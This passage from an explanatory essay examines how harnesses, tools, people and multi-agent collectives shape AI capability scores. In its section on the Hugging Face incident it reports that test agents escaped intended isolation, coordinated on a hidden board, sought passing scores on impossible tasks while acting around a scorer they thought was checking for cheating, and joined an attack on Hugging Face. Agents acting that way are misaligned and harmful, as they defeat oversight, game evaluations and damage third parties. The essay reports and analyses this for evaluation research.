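TNW objects that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. But the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, so OpenAI arguably sells the system too. The 62.7% score also came from an assembled system, a simpler one that ARC Prize built. Both systems combine a model with a harness, and the harnesses differ in how much information they retain for the model.

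A minimal harness also can't remove what a developer has taught the model in advance. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC Prize had published the format of the games, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, and found that it improved on the earlier Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning's results are consistent with training on puzzles of this type, but they don't establish what data Anthropic used. An assessor who wants to credit the model only with what it learns during the test has to examine its training as well as its harness.

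### The argument for testing the whole system

Burnell and colleagues give two practical reasons for preferring to test the whole system. First, developers often don't disclose how their systems work inside, and the components may be hard to separate, so an outside assessor may be unable to isolate the model. Second, even if she could, testing it alone would reveal little about how the system performs with its instructions and tools. They add that the human brain also has modules with different functions, but psychologists test the person as a whole.

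The practical reasons are strong, but the comparison with the brain only partly holds. A developer can move a model to another harness in an afternoon, while nobody can give an exam candidate someone else's memory, so it makes sense to ask what the model and the harness each contribute.

Burnell and colleagues concede the main drawback of their approach, which is that the intelligence credited to a model depends on the harness around it. They compare this to concluding that having a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Whole-system tests can also fail to measure what their designers intended, as when a system searches the internet during a test of historical knowledge. Their method requires giving the human sample the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer, but the test then measures how well both the humans and the system search, not what they remember.

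A regulator deciding whether to approve a product needs a score for the whole product, while a laboratory checking whether its new model reasons better than the last one needs to test both with the same harness. ARC Prize's two columns serve both purposes, as long as nobody compares figures across the columns.

### Crossing models with harnesses

Testing one model in two harnesses can show that the harness matters, but comparing its effect with that of the model requires running several models in several harnesses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Agents Fail*, using four general-purpose harnesses: DeepAgents, OpenCode, Pi CLI and Codex CLI. They kept each harness's own prompts, memory management and error recovery, and used the same tasks, permissions and resource limits for all four.

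The main panel has three models, four harnesses and six benchmarks. Each pair of model and harness attempted every task four times, for a total of 35,472 scheduled attempts. A fourth model, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, ran on only four of the benchmarks because it cannot process images.

One can split the average score of model *m* in harness *h* into four parts:

score(*m*, *h*) = overall average + effect of *m* + effect of *h* + interaction of *m* and *h*

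The interaction is how much better or worse a pair does than expected from the separate averages for its model and harness. Each kind of effect's share of the variation between scores is calculated from the sum of its squared values. The LOCA-Bench row below is from Zhang and colleagues, and the other rows apply the same arithmetic to the average scores they published.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Harness | Model | Interaction |
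|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCA-Bench | Long plans with a great deal of material to track | 67% | 9% | 23% |
| AgentSkillOS | Choosing skills and producing files | 58% | 11% | 31% |
| SWE-bench-45 | Repairing large programs | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| ClawMark | Office work over several simulated days | 30% | 29% | 42% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 13% | 58% | 29% |
| VitaBench | Customer service conversations | 3% | 86% | 11% |

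How much of an agent's performance comes from its harness seems to depend on the task. In this panel, the harness's share runs from 3% to 67%. LOCA-Bench requires a lot of context management, which is the harness's job. In VitaBench, Zhang and colleagues switched off the harnesses' own tools and let the agents act only through the simulated businesses' systems, which left the harness less to do.

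These percentages are specific to this panel, whose models are all recent. Adding a model from 2023 would probably raise the model's share on every row. The interaction also includes some chance variation between runs.

Interactions between model and harness are large enough to reverse rankings. On SWE-bench-45, DeepSeek beat MiniMax M3 by 36.1% to 30.6% when both ran in Codex CLI, but MiniMax won by 62.8% to 32.2% in OpenCode. Someone testing which model is the better programmer "by itself" would therefore reach opposite conclusions with two reasonable harnesses. Using one harness for every model, as ARC Prize does in its Standard test, makes the comparison consistent but may still favour one model.

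Kimi K2.7, another model in the panel, scored 70.4 out of 100 on ClawMark in OpenCode but only 12.0 in Codex CLI, even though every Codex CLI run ended normally and produced a result that the testers could score. A tester who had only the Codex CLI result would have badly underestimated what Kimi can do. Zhang and colleagues looked for runs in which Kimi stated in its reasoning that it would take an action but then failed to issue it. This happened in 40.5% of its runs in Pi CLI, where it also scored about 12, but in only 6.75% of those in Codex CLI. Within each harness, the affected runs scored only slightly lower than the others, so these missing actions don't explain the low scores.

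### Do stronger models need the harness less?

The harness may matter less as models improve, because a capable model should cope with an awkward interface. ARC Prize expects the best ideas from harnesses to move into the models themselves. The Decoder cites chain-of-thought prompting as a precedent. Users told models to reason step by step before developers trained them to do it unprompted.

The four models that Zhang and colleagues ran on the same four benchmarks don't follow this pattern. The first column of figures below is each model's average score across the benchmarks and harnesses. The second is the gap between its scores with the best and worst harness, averaged over the benchmarks.

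| Model | Average score | Distance between best and worst harness |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 40.3 | 32.6 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 38.5 | 13.6 points |
| Kimi K2.7 | 34.7 | 25.3 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24.5 | 12.5 points |

The strongest of the four models depended most on its harness, and the weakest depended least. This may be partly because a weak model has fewer points to lose. But DeepSeek scored nearly as well as MiniMax, and its score varied less than half as much across harnesses, so strength alone doesn't explain the difference. Four models are also too few to establish a trend. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5, a stronger model on most of these benchmarks, only in Codex CLI, so its dependence on the harness is unknown.

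The ARC-AGI-3 results allow a rougher comparison between Sol and Astra, both at maximum effort. Better memory raised Sol's score by 25 points, to 2.9 times its original value, and Astra's by 35.9 points, to 1.6 times its original value. Astra, the stronger model, therefore gained more points but improved less in proportion. The comparison is limited because Sol's scores come from public games and Astra's from semi-private ones.

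In Astra's table, the gap between the harnesses narrows from 80.5 points at low effort to 35.9 at the maximum. This is weaker evidence for the expected trend than it appears, because the adapter scores are all close to 100%, so any rise in the Standard score has to narrow the gap. A set of games hard enough to keep the adapter scores well below 100% would be more informative.

Other harnesses have produced large gains with strong models. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that Nvidia built, compared with its official score of 30.2%. Clearing every level doesn't guarantee a score of 100%, because the score also depends on the number of actions. Still, none of these comparisons suggests that the best models of 2026 no longer benefit from a harness.

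### Taking the harness away

An assessor might want to know what the model can still do without the harness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes testing a system three times. The first test leaves all of the system's support in place. The second weakens that support, for example by corrupting 30% of the entries in a database the system consults, or by cutting the context window to a fifth of its maximum length. The third removes as much of the support as possible, leaving a clean session with minimal context and no outside tools.

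Reynolds wants to distinguish "compensation", where the support extends an ability the model already has, from "contortion", where the support substitutes for an ability the model lacks. He illustrates this with invented scores for two systems that both start at 80% on retrieving facts. As their support disappears, one falls to 45% and then 20%, which he calls contortion, while the other falls to 70% and then 65%, which he calls compensation. He presents his thresholds as starting points that need data.

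For compensation, each step should cost less than 20 percentage points. A loss of more than 30 at the first step, or near-total collapse at the second, indicates contortion. Reynolds also compares the system's profile across ten cognitive domains before and after. If *r* is the average correlation between the original profile and the later ones, his index of stability is

(1 + *r*) ÷ 2

He asks for an index above 0.7, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.4. If all of a system's scores fell by half, the correlation would still be perfect, so he also reports the change in the average score.

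Reynolds argues that a system that scores 90% with contorted support and 45% without it has demonstrated 45% capability. He grants that people rely on notebooks and calculators too, but points out that they can still function when these tools break, though less efficiently.

ARC Prize's two harnesses come close to a removal test, though they weren't designed as one. If the Standard harness counts as a weakened version of the adapter, Astra loses at least 35.9 points at every effort setting, which is over Reynolds' limit. Sol lost 25 points on the public games, which falls between his two thresholds. Yet Sol lost a larger share of its score, 65% compared with Astra's 36% at maximum effort. Weak systems can stay under a threshold set in points more easily because they have fewer points to lose, so an assessor should also report the proportion lost.

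Astra's fall also probably does not show a lack of reasoning ability. The Standard harness took away Astra's memory of its own reasoning, except for what it wrote in its notes. A person who forgot her thoughts after every move would also play badly, and we would say that she had a poor memory. The fall does show that the model cannot carry its thoughts from one request to the next unless other software sends them back. This limitation would count against the model on a profile that scores memory separately, such as Hendrycks and colleagues'. But if the system boundary includes the adapter, the system has this kind of memory.

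Reynolds draws the narrower boundary. He evaluates a single model instance, treats retrieval systems and tools as external supports, and doesn't credit the model with performance that depends on them. This is consistent, but someone who draws the boundary around the whole product would see a drop in performance without those supports as damage to the system, much as we would if a person lost her memory. The test measures how much the supports contribute, but it can't show whether they are part of the system.

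Deciding what to remove is also difficult. A model can't play ARC-AGI-3 without a harness, so the third test always leaves some software in place, and the result depends on what the tester leaves. A model's score can also collapse when nothing has been removed. On ClawMark, Kimi scored 58 points lower in Codex CLI than in OpenCode, although both harnesses were fully equipped. That drop would count as contortion by Reynolds' first threshold. But since Kimi did well in OpenCode, which other models also use for other work, the more natural reading is that it worked badly with Codex CLI on those tasks. A low score in one harness is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, unless the model also does badly in others.

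Keeping the harness and changing the task is often a better way to find out whether the harness contains the solution. With a hand-made harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one, which suggests that the harness had supplied knowledge of the familiar game. Astra, by contrast, scored 99.9% on games that ARC Prize had not published, using an adapter whose features OpenAI had not built for ARC-AGI-3. This is good evidence that the adapter supplied memory and the model worked out the games.

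Removal tests are still useful for judging reliability. If OpenAI changed how compaction works, a company whose agent relied on it would need to know how far performance could fall, whether or not the lost performance counts as the model's own ability.

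## When do tools, people and separately run agents count as parts of one system?

Removing a component shows how much a system depends on it, but an assessor needs a further reason to put it inside the boundary. A person depends on her doctor and on the electricity grid, for example, and we count neither as part of her. Philosophers have looked for such reasons in cases involving notebooks and committees, and organisation theorists have done the same for firms. Their criteria carry over to tests of AI with little change.

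### The parity principle

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that some thinking happens outside the skull. According to their parity principle, a part of the world belongs to a cognitive process if it does a job that we would readily call cognitive inside someone's head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook. Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers think the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga.

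Clark and Chalmers don't count every reference book as part of its user's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there without checking. More tentatively, they add that he accepted each entry as true when he wrote it. They doubted that the internet met these conditions for most people in 1998, though they thought some files on a person's own computer might. By the same standard, the notes a model writes for itself during a game are a good candidate for part of the system. The search engine that agent B uses to find company filings is a poor candidate, since B has to judge which results to believe.

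In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008), Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that Clark and Chalmers confuse being coupled to a thing with being part of it. A kidney relies on the heart to pump blood, but the filtering happens only in the kidney. In the same way, Otto's thinking may rely on his notebook without happening in it. Adams and Aizawa also hold that cognition requires representations with a meaning of their own, whereas ink on paper means something only because people read it that way.

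That positive test is hard to apply to AI, since philosophers disagree about whether a model's internal states have meaning of their own. The point about coupling is stronger. Clark replied that a single neuron doesn't think either, and that his claim is about the whole system that includes the notebook. His reply answers the complaint that notebooks can't think, but it leaves open which couplings make a whole. We have to decide that by availability and trust, both of which come in degrees.

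### Weak links as boundaries

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, offered a criterion that doesn't mention minds. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he imagines a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room soon reach a common temperature, but the whole building takes much longer to do so.

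One can write the strength of interaction between components *i* and *j* as a number *w(i, j)* and arrange the numbers in a square table. If we can order the components so that the large numbers fall in blocks along the diagonal, with only small numbers elsewhere, the system is nearly decomposable and each block is a subsystem. Simon gives such systems two properties:

- In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others.
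- In the long run, each depends on the others only in aggregate. A room feels the average warmth of the room next door and is indifferent to which corner is warm.

For agents, *w* might be the number of messages they exchange per hour. Boundaries under this criterion then fall where few messages pass, and an outsider can find them without knowing what any message means. However, the boundaries are nested, and the right one widens with the timescale, from a single cubicle over a minute to the whole building over a day.

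Heavy communication between components is also a poor sign that they belong to one system. Two chess programs that play each other respond to every move, yet they are opponents. A single short message containing a password can also matter more than a thousand long ones. In Simon's building, a small amount of heat can't have such a disproportionate effect, which is why averages work so well there.

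### Groups that hold views

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit ask when a group is itself an agent. They say any agent must have states that represent how the world is, states that specify how it should be, and the capacity to act on the world when the two don't match. A person meets these conditions, and so does a simple robot that picks up fallen cylinders. A company can meet them too, but its members can't always reach a coherent set of views by voting on each question.

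Suppose three agents have to decide whether a bank should publish its financial report. They agree that it should publish only if the figures are correct and the analysis is sound.

| | Are the figures correct? | Is the analysis sound? | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second agent | Yes | No | No |
| Third agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion. To avoid this, a group needs a procedure that sometimes overrides the majority. The group could vote only on the two premises and derive the decision from them. It would then publish, although two of its three members would refuse. List and Pettit take cases like this as evidence that a group's views are not simply a summary of its members' views.

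The group agency criterion leaves out collectives that accomplish a great deal without a shared view. A market sets prices that no trader could work out, but it has no goals, and List and Pettit do not treat markets as agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), the DeepMind paper on the patchwork hypothesis, allows for both forms. Agents could make up a group agent, such as a fully automated firm, or they could trade in an economy where prices carry the information. If such an economy can be a patchwork AGI, then group agency is a stricter test than an assessor of capability needs.

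### Control by one operator

A simpler, everyday criterion is that components form one system if one operator runs them all, because that operator can test, change and switch off the whole. For example, a company that sells a chatbot with a built-in search tool takes responsibility for both, and customers rarely ask where one ends and the other begins.

A shared operator doesn't work as a general criterion. A cloud provider runs programs for thousands of unrelated customers, and nobody would call those programs one system. The criterion would also prevent agents A to D from ever counting as one system, however closely they worked together, because they have four different operators. It would therefore rule out the patchwork hypothesis by definition in the cases where the hypothesis is most interesting.

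### Why search spoils a memory test

A score is evidence of an ability only if nobody could get the score without it. If a woman with no books to hand correctly says when the Congress of Vienna ended, her answer shows that she remembers the date or can work it out from something else she remembers. If she has a search engine, she needs to write a query, pick a result, read it and copy the year, all of which someone who had never heard of the Congress could do. Burnell and colleagues warn that access to a search engine turns a memory test into a search test.

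Their framework lists tool use as a separate ability, under the generation of actions, so a successful search can count towards tool use but is not evidence of memory.

But Burnell and colleagues leave the mechanism of memory open and include built-in tools, so a developer could improve a model's "memory" by shipping it with a search engine, even though the model would know no more than before. Clark and Chalmers' tentative last condition helps here, because Otto's notebook holds what he learned, while a search engine mostly holds what other people wrote. If a memory test is meant to show what a system has retained from its own experience, a log of that experience is a much better candidate for inclusion in the system than the web.

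Giving the human sample the same tools, as Burnell and colleagues require, makes the comparison fairer, but the memory test still doesn't measure memory. It also raises the question of how much technology the people may have. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on artificial superintelligence (ASI), that people with unlimited tools could match an ASI at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. The report avoids this problem by comparing ASI with tens of thousands of experts who work for ten years with the technology of 2010.

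### Aids that hide a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues have a different worry about tools. Like Reynolds, they use the word "contortion" for an aid that stands in for a missing ability, and they think such aids give a brittle illusion of generality. For example, a model that can't store new information between sessions may seem to remember a whole codebase because its user has pasted all of it into a long context window. They think this takes a lot of computation and is likely to overload the model's attention, and they expect it to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated material.

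Their other example is search, which they think covers for two weaknesses. A model can't reliably recall facts from its training, so it looks them up. It also has no lasting record of its private conversations with a user, and a database of documents makes this harder to notice.

The difference between such an aid and a proper memory isn't obvious. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might be an added module, such as a small set of extra weights that the system keeps adjusting as it gains experience. Since that module would also be an add-on, their objection must concern what current aids fail to do, which experiments can partly test.

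Some of the evidence now goes against them. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that appends every action, its result and the agent's summarised plan to a log, which the agent searches by writing code. The agent can have about 100,000 to a million tokens in its context, but can search more than ten million in the log. The baseline was the same agent without the log, though it could still write its own notes. On the public games of ARC-AGI-3, the log raised the scores of three leading models by between 15.7 and 21.0 percentage points.

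The NetHack results bear more directly on long-term memory. NetHack is a dungeon game that can take over 10,000 actions and ends for good when the character dies. Fox and colleagues had agents play the same dungeon five times in a row and carried the log over from each game to the next. Agents with the log scored up to 2.2 times as high as the agent without it. The external log thus let the model benefit from experience long after that experience had left the context, an ability that Hendrycks and colleagues say models lack.

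This weakens the argument that such aids should be excluded because they stop working over long tasks, though it doesn't settle whether the model has a memory. A fairer reason for caution is that five attempts at one dungeon are very different from months of varied work, where an agent may not know what to search its log for.

### Solvers that Astra wrote for itself

ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, with a sandbox for running code. Astra built its own set of programs for each game. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it began with a program for finding its way, then added one for combat and another that modelled the patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the board.

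These solvers differ from Stockfish in where their content came from. Stockfish contains chess knowledge that other people supplied, so a chatbot that relays its moves shows no skill at chess. Astra's maze solver contains rules that Astra worked out while playing. The sandbox provided the real advantage of fast, exact execution, but it contained no information about mazes.

By the parity principle, the running solver is part of Astra's planning, because we would call the same search planning if a person did it in her head. Adams and Aizawa would say that the thinking stopped when Astra finished writing the program. But they could still credit Astra with finding the rules, which is what an assessor usually cares about. So where a tool's content came from is often a better guide than where the tool is located.

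Comparing Astra with people is harder. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, and it treats these runs as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Giving the testers an interpreter would satisfy Burnell and colleagues' condition but would probably change little, because the testers were about 500 members of the general public, most of whom presumably can't program. Astra's percentile would then partly reflect how few people write code. A sample of programmers would be a more informative comparison for these runs, because both sides would know how to use the tool.

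### When people do part of the work

Human helpers make this problem worse, because a person can supply almost any ability that a group of agents lacks. Tomašev and colleagues concede that human participation arguably makes the claim to patchwork AGI trivial, since a group that includes a capable person could easily do everything a person can.

They allow for some human involvement, depending on how much people do and decide. If the agents hand over only narrow, highly specialised tasks or physical work, and they alone set the objectives and coordinate the effort, the collective is still a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

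Most definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks, so paying someone to carry a parcel doesn't weaken a collective's claim to be AGI. Specialised cognitive work is a harder case. A collective might consult a lawyer about contracts, a radiologist about scans and a translator about Finnish, all on narrow questions. Each request satisfies the condition, but if there are enough of them, people supply much of the collective's breadth. The weaker sense needs a limit on how many domains people may fill, and Tomašev and colleagues don't give one.

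The requirement that agents set the objectives is also questionable. A user who asks a chatbot for a report has chosen its objective, but nobody concludes from this that the chatbot lacks ability. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability for this reason. The requirement makes more sense if "objectives" means intermediate ones, since breaking a vague request into a workable plan is cognitive work, and a person who did it would contribute a great deal. Even then, it is hard to reconcile with another passage in the paper that sets the requirement, which describes AGI as a mature economy of agents in which the main human role is orchestration and verification. If people do the orchestrating, the collective does not meet even the weaker version of the requirement.

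*From AGI to ASI* contains a test that avoids judging what counts as narrow. Genewein and colleagues consider defining superintelligence by "human obsolescence". If *S* is the system and *H* a large group of people, the test is whether

score(*S* with *H*) ≈ score(*S* alone)

The score measures general intelligence. In theory it would be a system's average performance over all computable tasks, but nobody can calculate that exactly, so an assessor would have to use a broad set of tests instead. If adding people doesn't change the score, it no longer matters whether the assessor counts them as parts of the system.

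Genewein and colleagues set the definition aside for two reasons. It is harder to meet than their preferred definition, perhaps much harder, because people working with a powerful AI may keep improving its results long after it has surpassed them. They also think the word "obsolescence" is misleading, because even if people could add no cognitive work, someone would still have to use the system for ends that people find worthwhile.

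They discuss the test only for superintelligence, and it would be far too strict as a condition for AGI. An ordinary person also does better with a team of helpers, and we don't conclude that she lacks general intelligence. But an assessor can use the same comparison, without requiring a particular result, to find out how much the people in a mixed collective contribute. Its results differ from those of Tomašev and colleagues' weaker sense.

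| What the people do | Patchwork AGI in the weaker sense? | Would the cognitive score fall without them? |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out physical tasks | Yes | No |
| Answer narrow specialist questions | Yes | Yes, if the agents can't answer them |
| Set the objectives and coordinate, while agents do the rest | No | Only if the agents are worse at planning |

In the second row, a collective still qualifies when people do part of the thinking, while in the third it doesn't, even if the agents could have done the work alone. The comparison seems the better guide for claims about capability, because it measures what the people add. The weaker sense is more useful for questions of control, where it matters a great deal who sets the objectives.

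### Boundaries from interaction graphs

When agents have different operators, there may be no list of members to start from. Tomašev and colleagues suggest inferring one from how the agents communicate. In an interaction graph, each agent is a point, and a line joins any two that exchange messages. The line can be thicker where traffic is heavier. They propose watching for "structural consolidation", the appearance of stable, high-traffic sub-networks that function as "intelligence cores". This is close to Simon's criterion, and uses software to find the blocks.

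One simple measure of consolidation is density, the share of possible lines that actually exist. A group of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. In the financial report, A exchanges messages with B, C and D, but these three don't talk to one another. Three of the six pairs are in contact, so the density is 50%. In general, a group that communicates only through one orchestrator has *n* − 1 lines and a density of

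(*n* − 1) ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)/2] = 2/*n*

With 100 agents this is 2%. A search for dense clusters would therefore tend to miss the most centralised collectives, even though removing a single agent would stop them. A search for hubs would find them, but it could also pick out a popular service, such as a currency converter, whose users are unrelated.

The graph also doesn't show what agents have in common without communicating it. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents may be copies of one base model, which makes conflict within the group less likely. Two copies can reach the same plan independently because they have the same weights and similar instructions, and the graph would show no line between them.

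Requiring stability can also exclude a collective that does its work and dissolves within minutes. Even a dense, stable cluster may be doing nothing remarkable, so Tomašev and colleagues combine the graph with measures of capability, such as how complex a task the best coalitions can complete and how often new collaborations produce something qualitatively new. On this reading, an assessor can use the graph to decide where to look, but she still has to test what she finds.

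### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing formed a collective that nobody had planned. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. It gave each agent its own task and sandbox, and meant to isolate them from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

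METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warn that this analysis may have exaggerated how well the agents being studied coordinated. The broad facts are still clear enough to apply the criteria to.

The parity principle fits some of the agents well. One agent handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a larger remaining budget. The newcomer noted in its reasoning that its predecessor had already inspected a certain piece of code, so it did not need to do so itself. It relied on the notes as Otto relies on his notebook. Trust was weaker elsewhere. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could verify who wrote them. By 13 July at least 19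 agents had posted keys for this purpose.

The incident also supports Adams and Aizawa's warning about coupling. The agents exchanged a lot of data with Hugging Face's servers, and the servers' responses shaped what the agents did next, but nobody would call the servers members of the collective.

On Simon's criterion, the answer depends on the timescale. An average of about 58 messages and files per agent over five days is little communication compared with the activity inside each agent, since many of their individual records ran to millions of tokens. The agents therefore count as about 1,200 systems over a few minutes, but as something closer to one system over days, divided into projects and small teams with identical tasks. However, the links between agents were stronger than near-decomposability allows, because agents did not respond only to one another's aggregate behavior. On 11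 July, hundreds of them left other projects in response to a single posted discovery.

List and Pettit's conditions are partly met. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they shared the aim of getting a passing score anyway. They also shared a picture of their situation. They believed that an automated scorer would read their records for signs of cheating, and this belief guided much of their work, though METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check. They could also act together. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and recipients passed parts of the work on to others. Nine of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that traced back to that agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for what they called the "collective".

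The board as a whole lacked a reliable way to settle disagreements. Agents developed conventions such as "hold", "veto" and "owner", which worked in some places and broke down in others. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when none came. A small team did much better. When the owner of a shared file stopped responding, a teammate considered whether to break the rule that only the owner could write to it. It looked at what another agent had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner thanked it when it came back. That team came close to being a group agent, while the board as a whole was more like a crowd with several organisers.

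| Criterion | What it picks out as one system | Difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Parity principle | Agents that relied on each other's notes | Trust varied across the board |
| Near-decomposability | Each agent over minutes, all 1,200 over days | Single messages redirected hundreds of agents |
| Group agency | Some small teams, and the whole only in part | No reliable way to settle conflicts |
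| One operator | Every agent OpenAI launched | Most never used the board |
| Interaction graph | The users of the board | An observer had to know the board existed |

Control by one operator is the least useful criterion. OpenAI launched all of the agents, so it would count tens of thousands of them as one system, including those that never exchanged a message. OpenAI also did not intend to run a collective.

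An interaction graph would have identified the board's users only if the person drawing it could see the board. Someone monitoring only the approved channels would have seen isolated agents. A graph of who wrote to whom would also have missed much of the activity, because METR counted about 63,000 messages with recognisable content and only about 25,000 of them addressed a particular agent. The evidence on the stability requirement is mixed. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. But a later group rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages, so the board's conventions outlasted many of the agents that created them.

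People set the original tasks, but the agents chose the joint projects and assigned the work themselves, so human help does not make this case trivial. The obsolescence comparison would need a second run with human security experts on the board. The agents also wrote and shared many of their own scripts, and these tools count in the collective's favour for the same reason as Astra's solvers.

The roughly 1,200 agents that used the board are the most sensible unit for asking what the agents could do together, since only they had access to one another's results. METR judges that this group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time, but finds it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

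Even so, the collective was not a patchwork AGI. Nearly all of its work was in one domain, computer security, so it didn't show much breadth. It also didn't combine complementary specialists. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model, and most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents differed mainly in their tasks, their remaining budgets and what they had already found out.

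## What changes when breadth and depth are measured on a collective?

When a single model takes a test, it answers every question. A collective needs a way to assign each question to an agent, and some tasks need several agents in turn. The assignment and the handoffs between agents can change how broad and deep the collective appears, even if the agents themselves stay the same.

### A pool of three specialists

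In an invented example, a developer pools three agents, one for law and tax, one for programming and one for chemistry. Each agent succeeds at only 20% of tasks outside the domains it covers. The pool passes a domain if it succeeds at at least 70% of the tasks there, and it counts as general if it passes all four.

| Task | Every task reaches the right agent | A router picks the right agent 80% of the time |
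|---|---|---|
| Law | 95% | 80% |
| Tax | 90% | 76% |
| Programming | 85% | 72% |
| Chemistry | 75% | 64% |
| One task that needs all four in sequence | 55% | 28% |

No agent passes in more than two domains alone. If every task reaches the right agent, the pool passes in all four and is general by this standard. With an imperfect router, let *q* be the share of correct picks, *b* the success rate of the best agent for the domain, and *w* the success rate after a wrong pick. The pool's success rate is then

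*q* × *b* + (1 − *q*) × *w*

The pool's chemistry score is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.64. Chemistry therefore no longer counts toward the pool's breadth, although the chemist is as good as before. For it to count, the router would have to pick correctly about 91% of the time.

Tomašev and colleagues expect agents in a patchwork to send each task to whichever agent has the most skill or the best tools for it. They also warn that a network might become general suddenly, when someone introduces a better way of distributing tasks. In the example, a new router that picks correctly 95% of the time would raise chemistry to 72% and make the pool general without any change to its specialists.

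The last row of the table is for a task such as deciding whether to buy the patent on a chemical process. The chemist checks that the process works, the programmer simulates its output, and the legal agent examines the patent and then the tax on the purchase. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the whole task succeeds 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75 = 55% of the time with perfect routing and 28% with the imperfect router. Without independence, the rate with perfect routing could be anywhere from 45%, if each step fails on different cases, to 75%, if the same cases are hard for every agent and the failures overlap.

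A pool can therefore cover many domains separately and still be poor at combining them. If a single agent had the same four success rates, they would multiply in the same way, but while working out the tax it might notice that it had misread the patent. Separate specialists can catch such a mistake only if someone shows them each other's work. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) draws a similar distinction for human groups, where division of labour suits tasks that split into parts but other tasks need close coordination. Most of the AGI definitions discussed earlier score a system domain by domain, so an assessor of a collective should add tasks that need several domains and report the results separately.

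The developer should also be careful when choosing the specialists. Suppose he has twenty candidate chemistry agents, each of which would succeed at 60% of tasks in the long run, and he tests each on its own set of ten tasks. There is a 97% chance that at least one scores 80% or more by luck. If he adds that agent to the pool and reports its score, he overstates the pool's depth, and the error grows with the number of candidates he tests. He can avoid this by selecting agents on one set of tasks and measuring the pool on another.

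### Which people to compare it with

A single median adult is too easy a comparator for a collective. If one adult in five knows a field well, the chance that at least one of twenty randomly chosen adults does is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. As long as they can find out who knows what, twenty ordinary adults would beat the median adult in almost every such field. A collective of agents gets the same advantage from numbers, and its members can also work in parallel. Passing the test would show that the collective has many different members, which the assessor already knew.

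Genewein and colleagues avoid having to separate individuals from collectives by setting a higher standard for superintelligence. They compare AGI with one person of median ability, but superintelligence with a large group of human experts. They point out that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances working at once. Under their standard, a system that outdoes any group of people is superintelligent however many parts it has.

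Their idealised human standard is the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the whole population could achieve, whether through its best individual or a team of the ideal size. In the example above, this gives the people a perfect router too. They also expect a superintelligence to do the same work perhaps ten times faster or more. Nobody can assemble such a group for a test, so the standard is useful for defining superintelligence but less useful for measuring a particular system.

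Genewein and colleagues also leave a wide gap between AGI and their bar for superintelligence. They place a system that matches human experts across a broad range of tasks, without exceeding them, somewhere in this gap and don't divide it further. Many collectives would fall into it, because they could outperform one adult by having many members and still be far from matching an entire research field.

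One option is to compare the collective with a human group that costs the same. If running agents A to D for a day costs as much as hiring two analysts, the assessor could compare them with two analysts working for a day with the same tools. But the result then depends on prices. If the price of running the agents halves, the same collective is compared with one analyst instead of two, and may pass without having improved. Matching by number of members is worse, because an operator can copy an agent as often as she likes. It seems best to state the size of the human group in the result, for example that a collective matches five analysts working for a week.

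### AI that does the work of an organisation

OpenAI has considered a scale that uses a collective as its comparator. According to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), which cites Bloomberg, the company had shared five levels internally:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation
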